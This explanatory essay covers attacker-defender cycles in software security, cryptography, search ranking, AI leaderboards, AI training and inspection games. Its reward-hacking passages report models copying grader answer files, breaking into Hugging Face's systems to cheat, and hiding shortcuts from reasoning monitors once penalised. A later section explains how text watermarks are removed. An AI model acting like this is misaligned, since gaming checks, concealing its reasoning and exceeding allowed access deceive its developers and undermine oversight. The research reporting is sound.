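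Defenders had spent years finding memory errors one by one and making them harder to exploit. From 2019 Google put more effort into preventing them by writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. The Rust compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that breaks its rules about memory. Other checks happen while the program runs. Google left most of the old code in place, because programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in code they have otherwise stopped changing.

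| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* gives the figures for 2019 and 2024, and Google published those for 2022. Vander Stoep (2025) reported the latest share on behalf of Google in *Rust in Android*.

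Part of this decline in the share of memory flaws came from an increase in other flaws. Dividing the number of memory flaws by their share gives a total of about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 240 in 2022, so other flaws rose from about 70 to about 160. Researchers may have looked harder for them as memory flaws became scarce. Attackers and defenders seem to have shifted some of their efforts to these other flaws, but the total number of vulnerabilities still fell.

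Vander Stoep put the density of memory-safety flaws in Android's Rust code at about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. The estimate is rough because it is based on a single flaw in some five million lines of Rust. Google caught that flaw before release, in a section where the programmer had switched off some of the compiler's checks, as Rust allows. Even if the true ratio were a hundredth, the change to Rust would have removed most of a class of attack without anyone having to predict the individual attacks.

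### Cryptography and the lattice results of 2026

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, so they publish their methods and invite others to break them. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition that began in 1997, in which rival teams attacked one another's designs. In 2011, ten years after AES became a standard, researchers published a way to find a 128-bit AES key in about 2¹²⁶ steps, when trying every key takes up to 2¹²⁸. This was the best published attack at the time, and although it cut the work by about three-quarters, it was still impractical.

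Many other systems, including those that let strangers agree on a key over the internet, come with a proof, usually that anyone who could break the system could also solve a certain mathematical problem. But nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard mainly because many people have tried to solve it and failed. According to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*, the cryptographer Tal Rabin described such assumptions at a 2024 conference as partly a social belief system, in which trust grows the longer a scheme survives.

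A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, so governments have been preparing to replace it. Many of the replacements depend on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen raised fears about these replacements by announcing a fast quantum method for solving a central lattice problem. Eight days later, other experts found an error in the method.

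In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped to improve attacks on HAWK, an experimental lattice scheme for digital signatures. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reported that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. The failure did little harm because nobody depended on HAWK yet, and the standards process is meant to find such failures at that stage.

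On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, which affected schemes already in use. An unreleased model had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular pattern keeps keys small and calculations fast. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on these lattices. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* explains that, under certain assumptions, enlarging the lattice adds less security than cryptographers had believed.

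The attack is useless at the lattice sizes people use today. The computing resources it needs grow more slowly than those of older attacks, but start so much higher that it needs fewer only for enormous lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) cites researchers who said that a machine able to carry out the attack would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains.

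The panel advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agreed. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. But the panel expected researchers to improve the attack. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the result a limited sign that someone might find weaknesses in structured lattices in future. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

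Cryptographic schemes usually stay secure only as long as nobody finds a better attack, and each failed attempt makes it a little more likely that a scheme will last. For that reason the cryptographer Chris Peikert has urged AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attacks as well as their successful ones. The review group also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly.

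Replacing cryptography is slow even with plenty of warning. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The Record reported in December 2026 that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

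### Whether attack is cheaper than defence

A well-designed cipher is a clear counterexample to Dennett's claim that advances in offence take fewer resources than the defences against them. AES encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes the defender about 40 per cent more work, but it multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸. The claim fits the early defences for image classifiers much better, since one small team got around seven of them.

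Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can also depend on how much both sides spend. They compared an attacker to an army facing a wall. The second half of the wall helps the defender much more than the first, because the army can walk around half a wall but may find a complete one very hard to get past.

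They applied this to software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each searching independently. The attacker can then expect to be left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws, as long as neither side's number exceeds *N*. With ten flaws in the program, the model gives these results.

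| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws left to an attacker who finds equally many | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

If a system has ten flaws and the defender finds and fixes five, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that still works, but if the defender fixes nine, the attacker has to find all ten. So if both sides get better at searching, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which also helps the defender.

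The pattern isn't universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the attacker would probably keep benefiting if both sides fired more missiles, because some defensive missiles always miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Their software model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the contest. In practice, programmers add them all the time, so a defender reaches the favourable end of the table only by finding flaws faster than new ones appear. Android's switch to Rust helps by reducing the number of new flaws.

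The model also covers only secret flaws, and many attackers don't need one. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap AI models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and most were things like default passwords and badly configured systems. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

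This supports Dennett's claim for one kind of defender, an organisation with thousands of old accounts and machines. It has to look after all of them, while an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot. Automation has made searching for that one much less work, but changing a default password also takes little work. These organisations are vulnerable mainly because they have put off many small jobs, and the agency still recommended ordinary precautions first.

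Better-defended organisations may not be safe either. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the cyber agency noted that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test shows that such attacks are possible, but not how their cost compares with that of a good defence.

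Cheaper attacks don't translate directly into more harm. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes a victim that was ready to give in to extortionists, who told it to wait until they had capacity. The cyber agency counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, against 204 the year before, but it may have counted them differently, and the later period ended just before the reported rise.

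Defenders can also use AI to search for vulnerabilities. In a pilot project, the agency used it on government code and found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone still has to check each issue, fix the real flaws and install the repaired software, while an attacker who finds one of the flaws first can use it straight away.

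## Gaming a score in rankings, tests and AI training

Congress took about eleven years to respond effectively to money market funds. A gaming cycle can run much faster when the control is a score that a computer can easily recalculate and often does. The owner of an online shop can change a web page, check its new position in the search results and try again, while the search engine can revise its formula and re-rank the whole web.

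### Web search and the trade in links

The first web search engines ranked pages mostly by the words on them, so some owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms. In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, described a measure called PageRank that used the links between pages instead. They treated a link as a recommendation, and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that had many themselves. A page's score is

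*PR* = 0.15 + 0.85 × *S*

where *S* is what the page receives from the pages that link to it. Each of those pages divides its own score equally among all the pages it links to. A computer starts with a guess for every page and recalculates until the scores stop changing. If every page links to at least one other, the average score is 1.

One person can fake links by creating many pages, although a link seemed harder to fake than a word because somebody else had to put it on their own page. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. If a spammer creates 1,000 of these, each with a single link to a shop, each passes on 0.1275 and the shop's score reaches about 128. If the shop then links back to all 1,000 pages and to nothing else, their scores rise, they pass more on, and the shop's score reaches 460.

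Page, Brin and two colleagues expected that businesses might buy links from important sites to manipulate their rankings, but thought the cost would keep this under control. As in the exam example, though, people will pay to fake a score as long as the prize is worth more than they spend, and a top position on Google became worth a great deal.

Over the 2010 Christmas season, the American retailer J. C. Penney came first on Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". The *New York Times* asked an expert to find out why, and he found links to the retailer on about 2,000 pages, many of them on unrelated sites. Google demoted the retailer by hand in February 2011, and for one search it fell from first place to 71st in about two hours. J. C. Penney denied any part in placing the links and fired its search consultants.

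In April 2012 Google automated such penalties with an update called Penguin, which noticeably affected about 3 per cent of searches in English. Site owners then worried that a rival could get them penalized by pointing bad links at them, and in October Google let them disown unwanted links. From 2016 Penguin mostly ignored suspicious links instead of demoting the site they pointed to. Rivals could then do less harm with bad links, but cheating also became less risky, since a spammer who got caught might lose only the money spent on the links.

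Honest links lost some of their value too. In 2005 the main search engines began to recognize a label that meant "don't count this link", so that spammers would gain nothing by posting links in blog comments. Wikipedia has put the label on its links to most other sites since 2007, so for years Google ignored these carefully chosen links along with the spam.

*Is Google Getting Worse?*, a 2024 paper by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, is the best recent measurement of the results. For a year they tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the results contained affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small portion of the product reviews on the web had them. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. Spam repeatedly entered the results, disappeared after an update and came back. Google's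 results improved a little over the year, and the company objected that product reviews are a poor guide to search in general. The objection is fair, and a single year can't show whether search is worse than it was in 2010. But product reviews are a good place to look for gaming, because a high position earns the most money there.

In March 2024 Google announced rules against mass-produced pages and against trusted sites renting out space to outsiders. It later said its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent, but didn't publish the data needed to check this.

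### The Leaderboard Illusion

AI companies care about rankings as much as shops do. Users of Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 as an academic project, see two answers from unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent.

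*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had tested several versions of a model privately, then published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of these, Maverick, went straight to second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it gave the public, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

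A developer who tests many versions and keeps the best can gain in two ways, one of which is luck. Every score depends partly on who happens to vote and what they ask. If the resulting error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical models will score about 15 points too high on average. To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

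Developers can also raise their scores by finding out what voters like. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Developers also receive the questions that users ask their models, and can train on those questions. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but barely improved its performance on other tasks.

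LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test private versions under a policy published in March 2024, and that large companies tested more because they built more models. It also pointed out that the training experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of Arena's own voters. It added that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

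The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena complained that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. LMArena is probably right about luck, because a lucky score doesn't last once people cast new votes.

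The leaderboard's operators were less convincing about people's preferences. In their first reply, quoted by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the tastes of millions of people. That is true if the leaderboard is only meant to show which chatbot people like. But buyers and journalists also use it as a proxy for general ability, and a model can become more likeable without becoming more able. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the operators need developers to keep submitting models.

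Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena (2026) adopted neither idea in the rules it published in April. Developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, but a privately tested model now carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer who wants a score before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also now lists the models it retires. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it had quietly dropped, when its official list of retired models contained 47.

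These rules deal with luck and swapped models, but a company that can afford 27 attempts can still learn more about the voters than one that can afford two.

### Reward hacking

In AI training the cycle is faster still, because a program can score thousands of attempts without a person looking at any of them. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the developer didn't intend, such as writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

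*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives a harmless example. OpenAI wanted to offer a "nerdy" personality, so it built a scoring model to reward answers that sounded nerdy. The scoring model happened to give answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher scores than similar answers without them. The models in training began to mention creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models. Without anyone planning it, several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins excessively.

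Other cases look more deliberate. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave models office-like tasks that they could do honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one, a model had to search a large log file for certain entries, but it found a file of correct answers meant for the grading program and copied them. In 72 per cent of the episodes that Thaman classed as reward hacking, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification.

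Some models cheat far more often than others. In 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared models on 25 test scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with 50.9 and 62.8 per cent. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon attempted to cheat in only 0.4 per cent of cases on a different test and never succeeded.

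Rates from different tests aren't comparable, because each test offers different opportunities for reward hacking. But the models in Gray Swan's comparison faced the same scenarios, so the wide spread in their rates suggests that reward hacking is not an unavoidable result of training on scores. Rogero found that some studies reported more reward hacking in more capable models and others reported less, so it doesn't simply increase with ability. Even a rate of 0.8 per cent means about eight cases in every thousand opportunities, and a busy AI agent may meet a thousand quickly.

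Asking a model not to cheat has had mixed success. In 2025 the evaluation group METR recorded reward hacking in 80 per cent of attempts at one task. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when it asked the model to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

Removing the opportunity works better. When Thaman closed off the easiest shortcuts, the rate across the models fell from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and they completed just as many tasks. But most of these models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have more ways to get around an obstacle. Rogero describes agents that lost access to leaked answers in one place and looked for them elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

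A model that learns to cheat on graded tasks may still behave well elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded tasks, but in ordinary conversation it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal version. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A user who never mentions a score might therefore see nothing wrong.

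### Penalizing the mention of a shortcut

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch reward hacking. Developers could also lower the score whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, as happened in one training run that Google later analysed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

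Signs of reward hacking in the answers themselves rose by 26 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The penalty was tested in a single small run, which did not lead to a product. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took.

The penalty applied to what the model wrote about a shortcut, so training made the model write about shortcuts less. A hospital that punishes staff for reporting errors faces a similar problem, although the model need not have felt fear. Google now avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal and instead uses it to repair the flawed tasks.

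### Dennett's watermark proposal

Dennett wanted speakers to earn trust, which is harder to arrange when a program can pass for a speaker. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* he proposed a legal ban on making or passing on these "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his comparison with the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes. Many photocopiers detect the rings and won't copy the note. Dennett admitted the system isn't foolproof, but said beating it costs too much to be worthwhile for almost anyone.

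He wanted AI companies to put a similar mark, or watermark, in what their systems produce. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the mark and interrupts with a warning. Anyone who disabled a watermark would face "horrific penalties", and the companies would be liable for misuse of their products.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, doubted the analogy with money. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argued that forgery had harmed rulers, who wanted to control the currency, more than it harmed society, and that penalties became milder as power passed to parliaments. He took the danger of deception seriously but feared that overreacting could lead to a surveillance society.

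The analogy also has a practical weakness. A forger has to reproduce one fixed design, but someone who wants to pass off AI writing as human can word the same content in thousands of ways and needs only one version without the mark.

In one common way of watermarking text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should come from the favoured half, and a count of 140 would arise by chance less than once in 100 million texts. If someone rewords a text that scored 140 so that half of it no longer follows the pattern, the count drops to about 120. A university that treated 120 as proof of AI writing would wrongly accuse about one in 350 honest students, because their writing would reach that count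 by chance.

Google's watermark, SynthID, uses a related method for text and other methods for pictures, sound and video. In 2024 its developers reported a test on nearly 20 million chatbot responses, and users rated the marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. The mark is weaker in factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and in text that somebody has thoroughly rewritten or translated. According to thezvi's *AI #169*, OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. Watermarks can therefore identify a lot of material from the big companies when nobody has tried to remove them. But people can run other models on their own computers without any watermark, so unmarked text wasn't necessarily written by a person.

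Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can be strong under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong, in their sense, if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. The proof assumes that the attacker, who doesn't need the secret key, can tell whether an altered answer is still good and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. It also assumes that enough of these changes will lead from one good answer to practically any other.

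To be useful, a watermark detector must avoid false accusations, so it must pass nearly all good answers that the marked model didn't write. After enough random changes, the attacker's text is close to a random choice from all the good answers, so the detector will almost certainly pass it too. Unlike the proof for randomized smoothing, this one favours the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the watermarks of three existing text schemes and some image schemes, with only a minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are better at judging whether an altered answer is still good. The theorem doesn't show that removal is easy, and Dennett only needed it to take more effort than it was worth. That may be true for a student with one essay due, but it is less likely to be true for a fraudster who can automate the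 removal once and use it on a million messages.

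## Whether the cycle settles when the moves are known

In the simplest contests, both sides have a fixed list of moves and know what each combination is worth, unlike in watermarking, where someone may still think of a new way to remove the mark. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may choose between their moves at random. But his proof doesn't imply that players who keep responding to one another will reach an equilibrium, or that they will like the one they reach.

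### The inspection game

In the inspection game, a person decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check. The person gains *b* by breaking the rule, but pays a fine *f* if the inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector *c*, and catching a violation is worth *d*. The fine is larger than the gain, and a catch is worth more than an inspection costs. The table uses *b* = 100, *f* = 1,000, *c* = 10 and *d* = 50.

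| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Person violates | Person −900, inspector 40 | Person 100, inspector 0 |
| Person complies | Person 0, inspector −10 | Person 0, inspector 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the inspector never checks, the person violates. The inspector then starts checking, the person starts complying, and the inspector stops checking because there is nothing to find.

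An equilibrium therefore requires both sides to choose at random. Each side's probabilities must also leave the other indifferent between its two moves, because someone who strictly prefers a move will always choose it. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. Violating earns *b* − *fq* on average and complying earns nothing, so the person is indifferent when

*q* = *b* / *f*

Let *p* be the probability of a violation. Checking earns *dp* − *c* on average and not checking earns nothing, so the inspector is indifferent when

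*p* = *c* / *d*

With the numbers in the table, the inspector checks 10 per cent of the time and the person violates 20 per cent of the time. If the fine doubles to 2,000, inspections fall to 5 per cent and violations stay at 20 per cent. The heavier fine discourages violations at first, but the inspector then finds fewer of them and checks less often, until violating is again as profitable as complying. Reducing violations in this model requires changing the inspector's payoffs. For example, halving the cost of an inspection to 5 halves violations to 10 per cent.

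### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to criticize the usual economic theory of crime, in which heavier penalties mean fewer offences. He compared a driver considering speeding with someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out without one, but the police patrol more when more drivers speed. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

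The same reasoning applies to rewards. If a welfare programme makes an honest life more attractive, the police can patrol less, and in equilibrium the crime rate is unchanged. Tsebelis extended the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and employees under supervision. In each case he expected larger penalties or rewards to reduce monitoring rather than misbehaviour, and he advised changing the monitors' incentives to reduce misbehaviour.

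As indirect support, he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This support is weak, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there isn't one.

The most important objection comes from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), who argued in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that Tsebelis's result fails if the policymaker moves first. Tsebelis had considered this case and thought the result survived. He reasoned that if the police checked more often than *b*/*f*, the public would stop violating, and the police would then want to check less. But this assumes the police can change their inspection rate, so it doesn't apply if they have bound themselves to one.

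Suppose that every violation also does 20 units of damage to the authority, whether or not the inspector catches it. This doesn't alter the equilibrium, in which violations do an average of 4 units of damage per person. If the authority could instead commit to checking slightly more than 10 per cent of people, everyone would comply, and the inspections would cost it only slightly more than 1 unit per person. A heavier fine would then be useful, because fewer inspections would deter everyone.

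Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, showed mathematically that an inspector can induce a state to comply with an arms control treaty by credibly announcing a suitable inspection strategy. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, modeled an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

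Hirshleifer and Rasmusen added that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for choices between separate options and for small enough changes in payoffs. A driver can choose any speed, not just whether to speed, and may respond to a heavier fine by speeding less. A large change can remove the mixed equilibrium. If the fine in the table fell from 1,000 to 90, it would be less than the gain from violating, and everyone would violate.

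The result also depends on the inspector gaining nothing extra from the fine. Avenhaus modelled ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The equilibrium inspection rate is still the gain from violating (here, the fare) divided by the fine. But the operator now also gains the fine when it catches someone, so the share of passengers who don't pay is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine would therefore halve both fare-dodging and inspections.

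Munich's actual inspection rate was close to the one in the model. In equilibrium, the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare-dodgers recognized the inspectors before checks began, and that passengers differed from one another more than the model assumed.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that Tsebelis's result holds in some games but not others, depending on how the players' payoffs are linked. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. Even the advice to change the monitors' incentives is disputed, as the title of Andreozzi (2004) suggests: *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result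 from the Inspection Game*. So Tsebelis's result is correct for the game in the table but isn't a general law about punishment.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the result on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, the computer put them into groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one of them, and received 10 for catching a theft.

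The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the low fine and others with the high one. In equilibrium, theft should be 50 per cent under both fines, while inspections should fall from 83 per cent with the low fine to 20 per cent with the high one.

Inspections fell under the heavier fine, but by less than that. Theft fell too, and the estimates suggested that the fine affected theft more strongly than inspection. When the fine was high, inspectors checked more and people stole less than in equilibrium. When it was low, the reverse was true. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people aren't as strategic as game theory assumes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reported the same pattern, also from 196 people, so the two papers probably describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent tests.

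Changing the inspectors' incentives produced similarly mixed results. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports an experiment with 200 people in which stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts. They also led to more inspections, although the theory predicts no change in inspections.

These experiments support half of the theory. People respond to the other side's incentives, so a controller who raises a fine should expect some inspectors to relax. But people also respond to their own incentives, a response Tsebelis thought would disappear. He did expect a heavier fine to reduce violations in the short run. The 15 rounds at each level may have been too few for that effect to wear off, especially since Rauhut found that people learned slowly in this game.

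### Cycles that average out

Now suppose the two sides take turns, each making its best response to the other's last move. They cycle endlessly through the four cells of the table in order. Over a full circuit, the person violates half the time and the inspector checks half the time. These averages are far from the equilibrium rates of 20 and 10 per cent, so this kind of cycle doesn't reach equilibrium even on average.

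The averages do settle if each side looks further back. In fictitious play, a method that the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950, each player makes the best response to everything the other has done so far. In our example, the person violates whenever the inspector has checked on fewer than 10 per cent of days so far, and the inspector checks whenever the person has violated on more than 20 per cent of them. If the share is exactly at a player's threshold, that player repeats the previous day's move.

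Suppose that on day 1 the person violates and the inspector doesn't check. The person violates again on day 2, complies until day 101, violates until day 127, complies until day 271, and violates until day 308. At the end of these four long runs, the share of days so far with a violation is 2, 22, 10 and 21 per cent. The share is approaching 20 per cent, but the person is still alternating between months of compliance and weeks of daily violations, rather than choosing at random each day.

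Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that under fictitious play, the averages always approach equilibrium in a two-player game with a finite list of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspection game doesn't quite fit, since the inspector loses nothing when a violation goes uncaught. But we can make it fit by multiplying the inspector's payoffs by *f*/*d* and then adding to each side's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other side does. Neither change affects anyone's best response, so Robinson's theorem applies.

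The theorem doesn't extend to all games. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample that amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores one point and a draw or a loss scores nothing. Under fictitious play, the players can repeat the same moves in long runs, each longer than the last by roughly the same factor. The latest run therefore always makes up a large part of the record, and the averages keep swinging. In the inspection game the runs also get longer, but they take up a shrinking share of the record.

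Later researchers studied players who adjust more gradually, by raising the probability of moves that have done well. With small enough adjustments, the averages over time in games of pure conflict still get close to equilibrium. But James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that with one standard method of this kind, the probabilities themselves move away from an equilibrium in which players mix all their moves. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas showed in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2019) that a small change to the method, giving extra weight to the most recent result, makes the probabilities converge too when the game has only one equilibrium.

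Whether a contest between known moves settles can depend on how the players learn as well as on the game. What the controller measures also affects whether the contest appears to settle. An authority that looks only at long-run averages may think that violations have settled at 20 per cent when quiet periods are alternating with waves of violations.

### When people copy whoever does best

Most people don't keep a record of everything an opponent has done, and may just copy someone who seems to be doing well. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied this kind of copying with a population of citizens who may commit crimes and a smaller population of inspectors.

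If both populations are extremely large, the rates of crime and inspection circle forever around the equilibrium. Over a full circuit they average exactly *c*/*d* and *b*/*f*, so a heavier penalty still doesn't change average crime, but it can cause higher peaks. In one calculation that started with half of the citizens committing crimes and half of the inspectors inspecting, almost everyone committed crimes at the peaks when penalties were very high. Inspections had become rare while crime was low and took a long time to recover.

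In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates some of the behaviours, and people who only copy others can't bring them back. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. At the low penalties, so many inspectors were checking that sometimes all of them ended up doing so, after which crime was no longer worthwhile. Crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

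When inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens, the outcome depended on the initial level of crime and not on the penalty. If that level was below *c*/*d*, inspectors stopped checking because they caught too few people, and everyone eventually became a criminal.

These endings should not guide policy, because they depend on people only doing what they have seen someone else do. One passenger who tries riding without a ticket is enough to bring fare-dodging back. The circling is a more useful result, since it suggests that a heavy fine can make enforcement less steady even if it doesn't change the average.

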